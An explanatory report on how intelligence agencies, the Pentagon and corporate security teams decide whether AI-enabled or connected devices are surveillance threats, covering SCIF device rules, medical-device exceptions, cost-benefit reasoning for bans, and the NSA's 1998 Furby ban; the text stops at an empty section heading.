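# How security institutions decide whether an AI-enabled device is a surveillance threat

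## What is being decided, and who decides

Security institutions such as intelligence agencies, armed forces and corporate security teams decide which electronic devices and software people may bring into sensitive places or connect to sensitive networks. Since the late 1990s, a growing share of these products has been able to listen, watch, learn from users or send data to a distant server. They range from the Furby, a talking toy that the US National Security Agency (NSA) barred in 1998, through phones, fitness bands and cars to the AI agents of 2026, which plan and act through tools and accounts instead of only answering questions.

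Institutions usually have more options than admitting or refusing a device. They can also admit it with restrictions, such as disabling its microphone or allowing it only in certain rooms. Official US documents use the term portable electronic device (PED) for anything a person carries that can record, store or transmit information. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), or classified room, is built and approved for the most sensitive intelligence. Before choosing, a careful assessor writes a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, how they could get it and what harm would follow.

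### How a device becomes a surveillance threat

A device leaks information only if it senses something, processes it, stores it and sends it, and someone hostile then obtains it, so a microphone in a room does no harm by itself. Storage may last only a fraction of a second in a device that transmits live, but every step is necessary. An assessor who can show that one of them fails has ruled out a leak by that route.

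| Step | What the assessor asks | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | What can it pick up, including through parts missing from the specification? | Teardown: opening the case and identifying the components |
| Process | What does it turn the signal into, and does that happen on the device or on a server? | Supplier's technical documents; a test of which functions still work with the network off |
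| Keep | How much can it hold, for how long, and who can erase it? | Capacity of the memory chips; a copy of their contents; supplier's retention terms |
| Send | By what channel, to which addresses, and when? | Traffic capture: recording what the device transmits |
| Obtain | Who could get the data from the device, the connection or the server? | Supplier's ownership and contracts; the law of the supplier's country; past breaches |

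The physical evidence is the firmest. A teardown shows whether the device has a microphone, and the size of its memory limits how much it can retain. Uncompressed telephone-quality speech takes about 8,000 bytes a second, so a chip that holds a few hundred bytes cannot store a conversation, even compressed. Traffic capture is weaker evidence, because encryption hides everything but the destination, volume and timing, and a device that sends nothing during a week of testing may transmit later. A device with no radio can still leak a recording if its owner carries it home.

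Many products are hard to examine this way. *Considerations for Managing Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (Boeckl, Fagan and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes many connected devices as "black boxes". The owner sees little of the software, may be unable to inspect the hardware and may not know which outside services the device contacts. The maker's cloud service may hold some or all of the data and may also control the device. An assessor then depends on the supplier's own documents for the later steps, and a remote update after the test can change the answers.

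The last step concerns people and governments, so laboratory tests cannot settle it. Even a well-built product leaves a risk if a state can compel the supplier to hand over the data on its servers.

Officials often argue from only part of the path. *Personal Electronic Devices*, a one-page U.S. Army table of risks at Fort Detrick, Maryland, repeats Army advice that a fitness band poses minimal risk with its Bluetooth and USB connections disabled. The argument is that the band then can't send its data, which is a good argument if somebody checks the settings. In 2026 a base security official told DefenseScoop that AI smart glasses record constantly while worn and that the data goes to outside cloud storage. A teardown and a traffic capture could test both factual claims.

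### Who decides

The official who approves a classified room also controls what may be brought into it. Under the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the head of each US intelligence agency approves that agency's classified rooms or delegates the power to one named official. A request to waive the common security standards goes to someone else, with a written statement of the mission need, so that no one can grant their own request.

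The Committee on National Security Systems' *Directive on the Use of Mobile Devices Within Secure Spaces* (2017) governs other secure government spaces. The approving official consults technical specialists and weighs the weaknesses of the device, the known threats, the sensitivity of the information, the neighbouring rooms and the building's exposure to technical attack. An official who forgoes a recommended countermeasure must accept the remaining risk in writing. FedScoop reported at the time that once a device meets the basic criteria, the decision depends on a judgement about mission need, and that permission for one area is "not a blanket approval".

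Software has a different approving official. NIST, in its glossary entry *authorizing official*, defines this as the official who formally assumes responsibility for running an information system "at an acceptable level of risk". The approval applies to the system, so it can cover many rooms at once. A government phone that will connect to a classified network inside a secure room needs approval from both officials. A department can also act against a supplier as a supply chain risk, which in US law is the risk that someone subverts a product to spy on, disrupt or degrade the system that uses it. One such decision can exclude a company's products from a whole department.

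The Pentagon has recently loosened its rules for software. In September 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced a five-phase scheme for cybersecurity risk that relies on continuous monitoring. Early in 2026 it added a monthly Barrier Removal Board. According to a law firm's briefing, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the board may waive requirements that no statute imposes, and authorisations to operate are among the "blockers" it is meant to clear. Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He was counting the harm done by refusing approval, which security rules tend to leave out. It is unclear whether a board with that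 mandate will give the same attention to the harm done by a leak.

A company security team has narrower powers but more freedom. It controls the firm's own offices, laptops and accounts. It can block a website overnight, negotiate contract terms with a supplier, or put a single gateway between its network and many devices that it cannot manage individually. Boeckl and colleagues recommend considering such a gateway. The team usually has no classified intelligence about who is attacking and no legal power to make a supplier open its code. If the firm works inside secure government spaces, the 2017 directive also applies to its staff.

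### Capability and intent

The word "threat" combines two questions, whether the device could leak (capability) and whether anyone means it to (intent). The capability question covers the first four steps of the path.

The intent behind a device is hard to establish because several parties could want to spy through it: the maker, a government with power over the maker, or a thief who breaks into the server. A device can therefore be a threat even if its maker has no bad intent. Conversely, a hostile maker can learn little from a product with no sensor and no way to send data.

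Intelligence services have long tended to judge threats by capability. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. She found that political leaders tended to rely on vivid impressions and their own theories, while intelligence organisations inferred intentions mainly from military inventories. She attributes the intelligence organisations' approach to organisational practice, since analysts can count weapons and track them over the years but have no straightforward test of an adversary's intentions.

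She writes about states, which are only partly comparable to devices, but the same practical reason applies. An assessor can count a device's microphones, but a supplier's promise not to listen is what scholars of signalling call cheap talk, because a dishonest company can make it as easily as an honest one. A supplier that leaves out the microphone, or lets customers run the software on their own servers, has given something up, which is better evidence than a promise.

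### When a ban is worth having

A restriction has a price too, and a fair judgement sets the price against the loss it prevents. A ban is worth having when

p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly chance of a leak without the ban, L is the harm the leak would do, r is the share of the risk that the ban removes, and C is the yearly cost of the ban. The form comes from Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, who applied it to American spending against terrorism. They also turned it round to find the break-even point: the ban pays only if p is greater than C ÷ (L × r). With $75 billion a year in extra spending, $100 million in losses per attack and a 45 per cent reduction in risk, the money would have had to stop 1,667 attacks every year to pay for itself. Nobody needs to know the true rate of attack to see that this one was lower.

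An over-reaction is a restriction that does more harm than it could be expected to prevent. An under-reaction is the failure to impose a restriction that would have done less harm than it could be expected to prevent. Both have to be judged by what was knowable at the time, so a later leak, or ten years without one, does not by itself prove whether the decision to admit or ban a device was right.

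The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the comparison behaves. The office has 500 staff.

| Invented figures | Toy, ordinary secure office | Phone, same office | Phone, most sensitive office |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, yearly chance of a leak | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| L, harm | $5 million | $5 million | $500 million |
| r, share of risk removed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
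| p × L × r | $450 | $40,000 | $4 million |
| C, yearly cost of the ban | $100 | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Is the ban worth having? | Yes | No | Yes |

The phone ban is expensive because each of the 500 people loses ten minutes a working day to lockers and missed calls, over 220 days, at $60 an hour. In the ordinary office, the toy should be banned and the phone allowed, even though the phone is a hundred times more likely to leak. The toy ban breaks even if the chance of a leak is about 1 in 45,000 a year, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify it. A sensible ban on a trivial object is therefore very poor evidence that the object was dangerous. C is never quite zero, because guards have to enforce the rule and staff may take the next one less seriously. The last column shows why the 2017 directive leaves the decision to the official who knows the room.

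A phone ban would clearly inconvenience workers at the Pentagon. *Pentagon adopts new restrictions on cell phones*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS in 2018, describes workers huddled near doorways and in the courtyard to get a signal. One official said discussions could start from "no phones in the building at all", but they ended with limits on phones in classified areas.

### When to inspect instead

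Inspecting a device is better than banning it outright when a ban would be costly, the threat is uncertain, and a test can settle the question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ban on fitness bands would cost $50,000 a year, and the assessor sees a one-in-five chance that the bands contain something that would cause $400,000 a year in expected losses. Without further evidence, the ban is cheaper, because allowing the bands would cost an expected $80,000 a year. But a $10,000 teardown would have a four-in-five chance of showing that the bands are harmless, and the institution would need the ban only if they weren't. Including the teardown, the expected cost in the first year falls from $50,000 to $20,000.

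The same $10,000 spent on the toy would be wasted, because it could save at most $100 a year. So institutions have little reason to examine objects that cost little to ban, and a mistaken belief about such an object can last a long time.

The Pentagon chose inspection for fitness bands. Under the Department of Defense's *Use of Wearable Devices DoD Accredited Spaces* (2016), anyone who brings one into an approved space consents to inspection, technical evaluation if necessary, and monitoring of its emissions. The local authority can keep a stricter rule in certain spaces. Any such scheme is weakest for devices that inspectors can't see inside and that receive remote updates. A test result applies only to the version tested, so a device that changes monthly would need a new test about as often.

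### Why rules are about capability

The comparison is difficult for devices because p, the probability of a leak, is hard to estimate. Mueller and Stewart could use decades of public data on terrorism, and they inferred from insurance premiums that a given property's yearly chance of attack was less than one in 30,000. No similar record exists for leaks through devices, because successful spying goes undetected, victims may classify what they do find, and new products have no history. Adversaries also choose their methods after seeing which devices are allowed in. Stewart and Mueller (2012), writing on aviation security, concede that quantifying threats is challenging but argue that it is necessary. For devices, the break-even figure is often the most an assessor can justify, but most decisions have been made with less.

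Incentives, like ignorance, favor refusing a device. Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows's observation that a politician who supports extra security can never be proven wrong, while one who opposes it will be blamed for any later attack. Approving officials are in a similar position. The 2017 directive requires them to document the mission need and the risk when they admit a device, but it doesn't require them to document what is lost when they refuse one.

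Institutions write rules about what a device can do because a guard can apply them at a door without estimating anyone's plans. The Director of National Intelligence's 2005 annex, *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, defined risk in terms of threat, vulnerability, probability and consequences, and defined risk management as reaching an acceptable level of risk "at an acceptable cost". But its operative rules sorted devices by whether they could record or transmit and whether someone could physically disable those functions.

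Such rules are quick and consistent, but they become outdated. The annex put language translators in its lowest group, which an approving official could admit without any precautions. In 2005 a translator was typically a pocket dictionary with a keypad. Many translators now send the speaker's voice to a server, and a guard using the old list, which the Director withdrew in 2010, would let them in.

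## Phones, fitness bands and hearing aids in classified rooms

The 2005 policy is no longer in force, but its scheme for sorting devices survives in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the handbook for building and running classified rooms. The handbook uses almost the same three groups and still lists language translators among the devices that need no precautions, a group that would include a cloud-based translator. Few published criteria for admitting devices are this explicit, so these are useful for examining what written rules can and cannot do.

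### Sorting devices by function

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sent agencies the 2005 policy with a one-page cover memorandum, *Intelligence Community Update to Director of Central Intelligence (DCID) 6/9* (2005), and gave advances in technology as the reason for the change. The policy assigned each device a vulnerability level based on what it could do, regardless of who owned it.

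| Level in 2005 | Test | Examples | What the approving official could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cannot record or transmit | Calculators, receive-only pagers, playback devices, infrared mice | Admit it without precautions |
| Medium | Can record or transmit, but someone can physically disable the function | Voice-only mobile phones, personal digital assistants, devices with microphones | Admit it after precautions |
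| High | Can record or transmit, and current technology offers no adequate fix | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, cameras, audio recorders, multi-function phones | Admit only government- or contractor-owned devices, for official business |

In addition to the level, the Director of National Intelligence required a full assessment of the device's weaknesses, the threat and the consequences of a leak. Only a device whose remaining risk was low could go in, so a phone with a disabled microphone might qualify. The policy barred all personal devices from classified rooms outside the United States, where the Director judged the risk to be higher.

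The 2021 handbook keeps the three levels but calls them levels of risk instead of vulnerability. In the 2005 policy, vulnerability was one of four components of risk, so a "low-vulnerability" device could still be a high risk in a room that a hostile service was known to be targeting. The handbook still requires a comprehensive risk assessment, but it bases the level on function alone and calls it risk, so a busy official could easily mistake the level for the completed assessment.

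The National Counterintelligence and Security Center made two substantive changes. Playback devices now count as low-risk only if they have no storage. A device that someone takes abroad and leaves unattended may not go back into a classified room, because somebody could have altered it. This second rule concerns the device's history, which the risk levels do not consider.

### What the precautions remove

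A sample table, *Portable Electronic Device (PED) Mitigation*, accompanied the 2005 policy. Each precaution in it breaks one step of the path from sensor to adversary:

- **Microphones.** Someone cuts or disables the wires. A laptop instead gets a plug in its external microphone port, which disconnects the internal microphone.
- **Infrared ports.** Metal tape at least three thousandths of an inch thick covers the whole port while the device is in the room.
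- **Voice-only phones.** The owner switches the phone off and takes out the battery.
- **CD players.** Only commercially produced discs may come in, which stops people from carrying data on discs they have made themselves.

The table prohibited other functions outright instead of listing precautions. For privately owned devices, it barred radio transmitters, cameras, audio recorders and memory sticks.

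An inspector can check nearly all of these precautions by eye. A phone without a battery cannot transmit, so nobody has to trust the manufacturer or understand the software. That advantage has shrunk because most current phones have sealed batteries, and a microphone switched off in a settings menu is off only if the software works as described.

Anyone bringing in a device had to agree in writing that the government could seize it for forensic examination and would not be liable for damage or lost data. The 2021 handbook still includes this condition. It probably discourages people from bringing devices they do not need, but it also discourages some who do need them.

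A footnote in the 2005 table exempted medical devices, such as hearing aids and pacemakers, from all these requirements if the wearer had written approval, but it gave no criteria for granting that approval.

### The 2016 memo on fitness bands

In March 2016 the Defense Department admitted a whole class of wireless devices to its secure spaces. Its memo covers spaces approved for information up to Top Secret but excludes classified rooms, where the department's chief information officer has no authority. The Department of Defense's *Guidance for Introduction and Use of Wearable Fitness Devices*, which accompanied the memo, sets these conditions:

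- The band is on sale in the United States or in military exchange stores, and its maker markets it mainly for tracking fitness or sleep.
- It has no camera and no microphone.
- The wearer can disable any wireless function other than Bluetooth, and does so.
- It meets the US radio-emission standard for household equipment, or is exempt from it.
- It receives software updates only from the vendor.
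- The wearer holds a clearance at the level of the space.
- The wearer leaves charging cables outside and never connects the band to a government system.

The exemption for Bluetooth is surprising because the handbook lists Bluetooth devices as an example of high risk. The department's FAQ says the memo followed the policies of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which already allowed Bluetooth bands in classified rooms, but it does not give the underlying assessment. The U.S. Army advice repeated at Fort Detrick was stricter, rating the risk as minimal only if Bluetooth was off.

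The looser position on fitness bands is defensible because a band without a microphone or camera has little to send. The memo separately addresses the risk that a band could be used to get into a computer, and it bars wearers from synchronising one with a phone in or near the space. However, it permitted GPS two years before a public map of fitness data exposed military sites abroad. The memo covered what a band might pick up inside a secure room, but not what it might record on a run outside.

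The Department of Defense declined to publish a list of approved models because the market was moving too fast. Conditions for approval go out of date less quickly than lists, but they require someone at each site to find out whether a particular band has a microphone. Smartwatches fall outside the blanket approval because they often contain microphones, cameras and cellular radios. Noise-cancelling headphones are also excluded because they use microphones to detect the sound they cancel.

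Local officials kept the right to refuse the bands. The memo allows this when the space mainly involves another intelligence agency's material and that agency wants the restriction, when the space houses another agency or a foreign partner that wants it, or when the work supports clandestine or covert operations. The published answers are broader and let any command prohibit the bands if it does not want to admit them.

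### The 2018 memo on phones in the Pentagon

The fitness map also prompted the Pentagon to review every kind of portable device. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the resulting policy in May 2018. It applied to the Pentagon and its supporting buildings in Arlington County, Virginia, and covered any portable device that could transmit wirelessly and had its own power source. Staff and visitors had to switch these devices off and leave them in containers outside areas where people handled or discussed classified information.

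According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Bans Personal Devices from Classified Areas*, the under secretary for intelligence and the chief information officer could grant exceptions for certain government-issued devices, but nobody could grant one for a personal device. Cellular medical devices were reviewed individually. Defense One's *DOD tightens rules on personal mobile devices* (2018) reported that unclassified government devices that staff used in place of desktop computers could stay temporarily, with precautions such as a disabled camera, and that compliant models were to replace them within 180 days.

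Baldor (2018), in *AP report*, quoted Garry Reid, the Pentagon's director for defense intelligence, as saying that most such devices "should never get anywhere near a classified workspace". Baldor reported that the memo largely clarified existing practice but added enforcement, including random inspections and the possible loss of a security clearance. Officials had no estimate of what the new lockers would cost, so they had not compared the rule's full cost with its benefit. But restricting phones only where people discuss secrets avoided most of the cost of banning them throughout a building where more than 25,000 people work.

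The memo did little to stop fitness trackers from revealing where soldiers jog overseas, which was the problem that had prompted it. It left trackers without microphones or cellular connections to a separate policy, and storing devices in lockers outside Pentagon conference rooms does not hide the locations of soldiers abroad.

### Who may grant an exception, and for what

Exceptions for non-medical devices generally have to serve the mission. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) bars radio transmitters from a classified room until a technical specialist has found the risk low and the approving official has agreed. If the room cannot meet a standard, the approving official applies to the agency head or a delegate for a waiver. The application must identify the standard, the precautions considered and found insufficient,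 the justification, the remaining risk, the steps that will reduce it and the date by which the room should comply. Once a room has a waiver, other agencies no longer have to accept it as suitable for their own secrets.

In other secure government spaces, the Committee on National Security Systems bars devices that the government does not manage. The head of a department may waive this ban case by case for a documented mission need, and must review each waiver at least once a year.

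Hearing aids fit this scheme badly because the mission seldom requires a particular hearing aid, even though the employee needs it. Refusing it may keep a skilled person out of the workplace altogether. *The Future of Secure Work* (2024), a working-group paper from the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center (ATARC), describes a "NO" culture in which organisations routinely banned wearable medical devices from secure spaces.

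The Director of National Intelligence changed the test for medical devices in April 2024 with Intelligence Community Directive 124, *Electronic Medical Devices*. The directive covers devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved and that can acquire, store, send or receive data. It requires agencies to make every reasonable effort to permit them in classified rooms.

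Suppose an analyst is about to start using an insulin pump that reports its readings over Bluetooth. The analyst has to apply before taking it into the room. At least two officials review the request, one from security and one who understands accessibility. They have 30 days, and must move faster if the request is urgent. They weigh six things:

1. the effect on the user;
2. the effect on the mission;
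3. what the device can physically and technically do;
4. the protections the room already has;
5. whether other agencies have approved the device, and with what precautions;
6. what further precautions the agency could take.

If the officials approve the pump, the approval lists the rooms it covers and lasts at least a year, unless the device is for short-term use. If some risk remains, the head of the agency or a delegate may accept it in writing. If neither does, the agency refuses the request. It must explain why in terms a non-specialist can follow and include unclassified information that the analyst can show to a doctor. The analyst may appeal once, to a senior official from an office that took no part in the refusal, and should have an answer within 15 days.

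This procedure requires officials to give reasons for a refusal, unlike the 2017 directive for other secure spaces. But ODNI gives no weights for the six considerations, so two agencies could study the same pump and disagree. The directive tries to limit such disagreements by having agencies share their lists of approved and refused devices and accept one another's approvals where practical.

A hearing aid is harder to judge than an insulin pump. The pump doesn't need a microphone, and a leaked glucose reading reveals nothing about the conversation in the room. A hearing aid has to pick up speech to work, so disconnecting its microphone isn't an option. Reviewers therefore have to look at what it does with the sound, such as whether it stores it or can stream it, and to what device. The ATARC paper recommends independent testing of what medical devices transmit. It also suggests sensors that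 detect unapproved transmitters, and lists of models that have already passed.

Guidance from the nuclear weapons agency, which ATARC reproduces, does not restrict medical devices but bars the phones that many of them connect to. Someone who depends on a phone to read a pump or receive its alarms may therefore need more than approval for the pump.

### Which rules apply now

ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 705, on classified rooms, and Directive 124. According to a notice above the list, the intelligence community's policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction".

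That review could matter for medical devices. The 2024 directive is justified partly by the need for diversity and inclusion, and it makes the intelligence community's diversity chief responsible for carrying it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a dated list, shows that the Director withdrew the separate diversity directive in January 2025, but it shows no change to Directive 124. The directive on employing people with disabilities, which supports a separate route to approval, also remains in force, with amendments from March 2025. It is unclear who now oversees the medical rules.

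In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) told clients of the law firm Holland & Knight that ODNI had made the largest update to Directive 705 in 15 years, including heavier shielding of classified rooms against radio signals. The official record gives little support for this. The Federation's list dates the directive to May 2010 and shows no amendment in 2025. The list is not conclusive, because it also omits an earlier technical amendment that only reassigned responsibilities. In any case, the changes that Stolley and colleagues describe mainly concern walls, cabling and monitoring, and would not change the three device levels.

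STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025), a copy of a Defense Department inspection checklist dated December 2025, still cites the 2017 directive for other secure spaces. Inspectors check that any site allowing portable devices near classified systems has written approval and has had a specialist assess the risk of stray signals. It is less clear whether the 2016 and 2018 memos still apply in their original form.

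### Four devices put through the criteria

The fourth item in this table is an AI pendant, a device worn around the neck that listens continuously and sends speech to a cloud assistant, which answers questions or writes summaries.

| Device | Level in the 2021 handbook | What decides the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive-only pager | Low | It cannot transmit | The approving official may admit it without precautions |
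| Fitness band with Bluetooth | High, because of the radio | It has no microphone or camera | Admitted to many secure Defense Department spaces; in classified rooms the agency's own policy decides |
| Bluetooth hearing aid | High, because of the microphone and radio | It is an FDA-cleared medical device | Individual review, with a strong presumption in favour |
| Always-listening AI pendant | High, because of the microphone and radio | It is a personal recording device with no medical status | It stays outside |

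The hearing aid and the pendant have much the same hardware, including a microphone and a radio, and both must pick up speech to be useful. But the hearing aid is a medical device, so refusing it has more serious consequences, and its wearer has a right to a reasoned decision.

A deaf employee might ask for a pendant that turns speech into captions. Directive 124 would not cover it without FDA clearance, but ODNI lets agencies approve other health products as an accommodation for a disability or on a licensed medical provider's written recommendation. Reviewers would then have to decide whether a commercial server could receive what people say in a classified room. None of the six considerations mentions the company that runs the server. The closest thing to a criterion is a nonbinding suggestion in the ATARC paper to require medical device vendors to protect information in their cloud services.

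### Devices that learn

The AI in the pendant does not affect the decision. The rules would exclude a tape recorder with a radio link for the same reasons. This approach is good enough for most AI products, since those that need to hear their users have microphones and those that rely on a cloud assistant have radios. The difficult cases are devices that have neither, and devices that the rules allow despite their microphones or radios.

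The official definition of a portable device covers devices that store, record or transmit text, images or audio. A pendant that deleted its audio and kept only a transcript would be covered, because a transcript is text. A device that learns may keep settings it has adjusted based on what it has heard or read, and the rules do not address whether those settings count as stored information. A hearing aid that adapts to the acoustics of its wearer's office probably retains nothing useful to a spy, but a spell checker that learns its owner's vocabulary could carry the name of a secret programme out of the room. Spell checkers and translators are both in the lowest risk group.

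Learning and updates also change what a device can do after approval. The existing rules only partly address this. Directive 124 requires a new request whenever a device's capabilities change, but this depends on the wearer noticing that an update has added a function. The 2016 memo accepts only the vendor's own updates, which protects against outsiders tampering with the software but not against the vendor adding a listening feature. The Committee on National Security Systems requires continuous review of approved devices and their capabilities, which comes closer to what a learning device needs but takes much more work.

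The levels also depend on the kind of signal a device collects, not on what software can infer from it. Under the 2016 memo, a motion sensor is acceptable no matter how much later software could infer from its data.

### Whether people follow the rules

Explicit criteria protect a room only if people apply them. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024) examined compliance for laptops, phones and tablets that the department configures to access Secret information, often from outside secure buildings. Conditions favoured compliance because the government owned the devices, each programme had a manager, and every user was supposed to sign an agreement.

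The auditors examined the Defense Information Systems Agency, the European Command, the headquarters of the Special Operations Command and that command's Central component. None kept complete inventories. The Defense Information Systems Agency's records lacked four of the six required kinds of information, including users' names and serial numbers. Auditors telephoned 26 of its users and found three serial numbers that did not match the records and two devices that were listed as issued but had already been returned. The Special Operations Command took more than seven months to compile a list of its components' devices.

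The rules for access to these devices, like those for admitting a device to a secure room, require a documented mission need. The Defense Information Systems Agency could not produce a justification for any of the 26 users, and said the files were corrupted. For 8 of 21 users sampled at the European Command, the stated reason was vague, in one instance only "COVID-19". The Special Operations Command had no written justification for any of the eight users sampled at its headquarters and Central component. User training and agreements also left out required content, and the organisations did not review their incident response plans every year.

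The DoD Inspector General attributed the failures partly to the pandemic, which sharply increased demand for the devices from March 2020. This surge explains why the organisations issued so many so quickly, but it is a weaker explanation for why inventories were still incomplete in January 2024. The samples were not statistical, so the percentages cannot be generalised to the whole department, and much of the published report is redacted. The audit also did not test whether people take personal phones into classified rooms. Missing paperwork does not show that anything leaked, but it is fairly strong evidence that officials under pressure let the written justification lapse first. Under the rules for secure rooms, that justification is the main check against wrongly admitting a device.

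Of the auditors' 40 recommendations, 19 remained unresolved when the report came out in December 2024, including 14 to which the Special Operations Command had not replied. By then the department had begun to rely on equipment as well as paperwork and self-reporting. According to Military Embedded Systems' *New security standards for electronic device detection* (2024), Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered plans in June 2023, due by the end of September 2024, for systems that detect electronic devices inside classified rooms and similar facilities.

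## The NSA's ban on the Furby toy

In December 1998 the NSA told its staff to keep the Furby out of its buildings, incorrectly saying that the toy had a built-in recorder. The ban is easier to defend than this reason, because the agency already barred personal recording equipment and lost very little by keeping out a toy.

The furry, owl-like toy sold for about $30 and became the American craze of that Christmas. Evidence about the ban comes from press reports of January 1999 and from more than 60 pages that the NSA released 25 years later under the Freedom of Information Act. 404 Media (2024) reported that the requester, known online as kotaKat, filed the request because nobody had ever produced the memo. The released papers (NSA, 1999) consist of an internal email list discussion, memoranda, policy questions and notes of press contacts. VanHooker (*Furby Information*) obtained NSA records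 on the toy through a separate request.

### The staff discussion and the alert

PC Gamer's *NSA spies panicked over 'AI' Furbies way back in the late 90s* quotes a message in which an employee reported that "a new toy on the market contains an Artificial Intelligence chip". The employee understood that the toys could "learn from nearby speech patterns" and repeat them, and asked for official guidance. HeinOnline's *Fur-bidden Tech* (2024) includes another message, whose writer called the toy a "Fropie" and described the concern as "a writeable chip".

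The agency replied on 10 December 1998 with a notice headed "Furbie Alert". It reminded staff that they could not bring in their own photographic, video or audio recording equipment, and added that this included "toys, such as 'Furbies' with built in recorders". It told anyone who had already brought one in to ask a security officer for guidance. The NSA was therefore applying an existing rule to the toy, based on a claim that it contained a recorder.

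Staff on the email list were less sure of the facts. One speculated that the toy's infrared port could store signals from classified wireless systems nearby. Another pointed out that speech processing usually involves keeping short samples of sound, and asked whether the toy erased them. This employee considered a study but concluded that "asking people to leave them at home sounds easier".

*When the NSA Investigated Furbies* (2024), an unsigned blog post, adds that some staff worried about hidden equipment and about the precedent of letting electronic toys into secure areas. It also says the agency quickly established that the toy did not record. That account is hard to reconcile with the alert, and Hackaday's *The NSA's Furby Artificial Intelligence Scare* concluded from the released documents that nobody at the NSA seemed interested in opening a Furby.

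### The leak and the press

An employee leaked the alert to the Washington Post, which published Vernon Loeb's story on 13 January 1999. Loeb wrote that the toys "supposedly repeat what they hear", according to a copy that a mailing list reposted as *NSA Declares Furbys a Security Threat*. A Capitol Hill source told him that NSA officials feared people would take the toys home, where "they'd start talking classified".

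Several newspapers made fun of the agency while repeating its mistake. The Seattle Times' *Spy Agency Gets Ruffled Over Furby* (1999) reprinted Loeb's sentence but left out the word "supposedly". The Associated Press story in Deseret News, *Pssst Furby banned from spy agency*, described the toy as having both a fixed vocabulary of 200 words and an "ability to repeat some of what it hears". Marshall (1999), in *Furbies banned at US spy base*, told British readers as fact that the toy mimicked its owners' speech.

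The NSA told reporters that it prohibits outside recording equipment in its work spaces, including "any items with built-in recording features". Its statement did not mention the Furby, so the agency neither defended nor corrected its claim. Officials wrote an internal memo on limiting the damage and listed the outlets that had covered the story. According to The Hustle's *Furby or foe?*, they also threatened the leaker with legal action. Some employees had urged colleagues to end the email discussion because a records request might make it public.

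### How the toy worked

Edgar (2000) took a Furby apart for *What's Inside A Furby?*, an article in an Australian electronics magazine. The toy had a microphone, a light sensor, a tilt switch, touch switches, and an infrared transmitter and receiver. Two custom chips ran the program and produced the speech. A small memory chip probably held the toy's name, its stage of development and the habits it had learned, so that they survived a change of batteries.

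A Furby left the factory with every word it could say already programmed. A new one spoke only Furbish, an invented language. After it had said a Furbish phrase a certain number of times, its program apparently replaced the phrase with the English equivalent. Patting the toy on the back just after it did something also made it do that more often, so an owner who patted it after a favourite phrase would hear that phrase more and could easily believe they had taught it to talk.

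Furby's inventor, David Hampton, called the toy's learning "a complete illusion" in MEL Magazine's *Furby, International Spy* (2021). Hampton put its vocabulary at 700 or 800 words and Edgar put it at 160, but both described it as fixed.

The memory chip was of a type that holds 1,024 bits (128 bytes), enough for about a sixtieth of a second of telephone-quality sound. Even at 2,400 bits a second, a rate used in secure government telephones of the period, speech would have filled the chip in under half a second. The microphone seems to have registered little except loudness. An owner who dismantled a broken Furby reported in the forum post *Furby autopsy* that it reacted to loud noises but could not tell one from another.

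The infrared port, which worried one NSA employee, could exchange only 16 different signals with other Furbys. Hampton put its range at three or four feet. One Furby could use it to pass a pretend cold to another, so that both sneezed.

### What an inspection would have found

Roger Shiffman, the owner of the manufacturer, Tiger Electronics, told CBS News' *Talking Toy Or Spy?* that the toy had "absolutely no ability to do any recording whatsoever". He said the company would gladly have told the NSA so, but nobody had asked. Snopes quotes a later company statement ending "Furby is not a spy!", although it could not find the original. It also found no recording device in the toy's patent. To a security officer, the denial was weak evidence because the company could have made it whether or not it was true, and the patent was little better.

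The company had also encouraged the belief it was now denying. Before Christmas, its publicity manager described the Furby as the closest thing possible to a living creature (Science Musings, 1998). In the same CBS interview as the denial, Shiffman said the toy had artificial intelligence.

Independent evidence was easy to find. On 14 January, the day after the Post story, Miller (1999), in *Furby spies infest the NSA*, told a mailing list that the toy's words were preprogrammed and gave the addresses of two websites about its internal parts. A technician with a screwdriver could probably have identified the microphone, the infrared parts and the memory chip in an afternoon. The size of the memory would have ruled out the suspicion that the toy was a recorder. The inspection would also have shown that the toy did contain a writeable chip, as one employee had worried.

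A quick teardown could not have shown what program a Furby was running, because its two custom chips were encased in epoxy. In January 1999 an engineer, Peter van der Linden, offered $250 to anyone who could make a Furby reprogrammable. According to *Hacking the cuteness out of Furby* (Gibbs, 2000), the winner, Jeffrey Gibbons, replaced the circuit boards because getting inside the chips was too difficult.

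Within days, Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who moderated the computer-hazards forum RISKS Digest (1999), noted that a preprogrammed Trojan horse, a hidden function inside an innocent-looking product, might record how people responded to the toy. In a comment on a joke by Mellor (1999), in *Risks of Furbies*, he suggested that the toy might also contain a concealed memory that would replay a day's conversations when someone spoke a secret phrase, or counters that tallied certain spoken keywords.

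The Furby could not plausibly have stored eight hours of speech, which at 2,400 bits a second needs more than eight million bytes. Word counters would have fitted in its memory, but the toy would then have had to recognise words, which takes far more than a loudness detector.

### Who else restricted it

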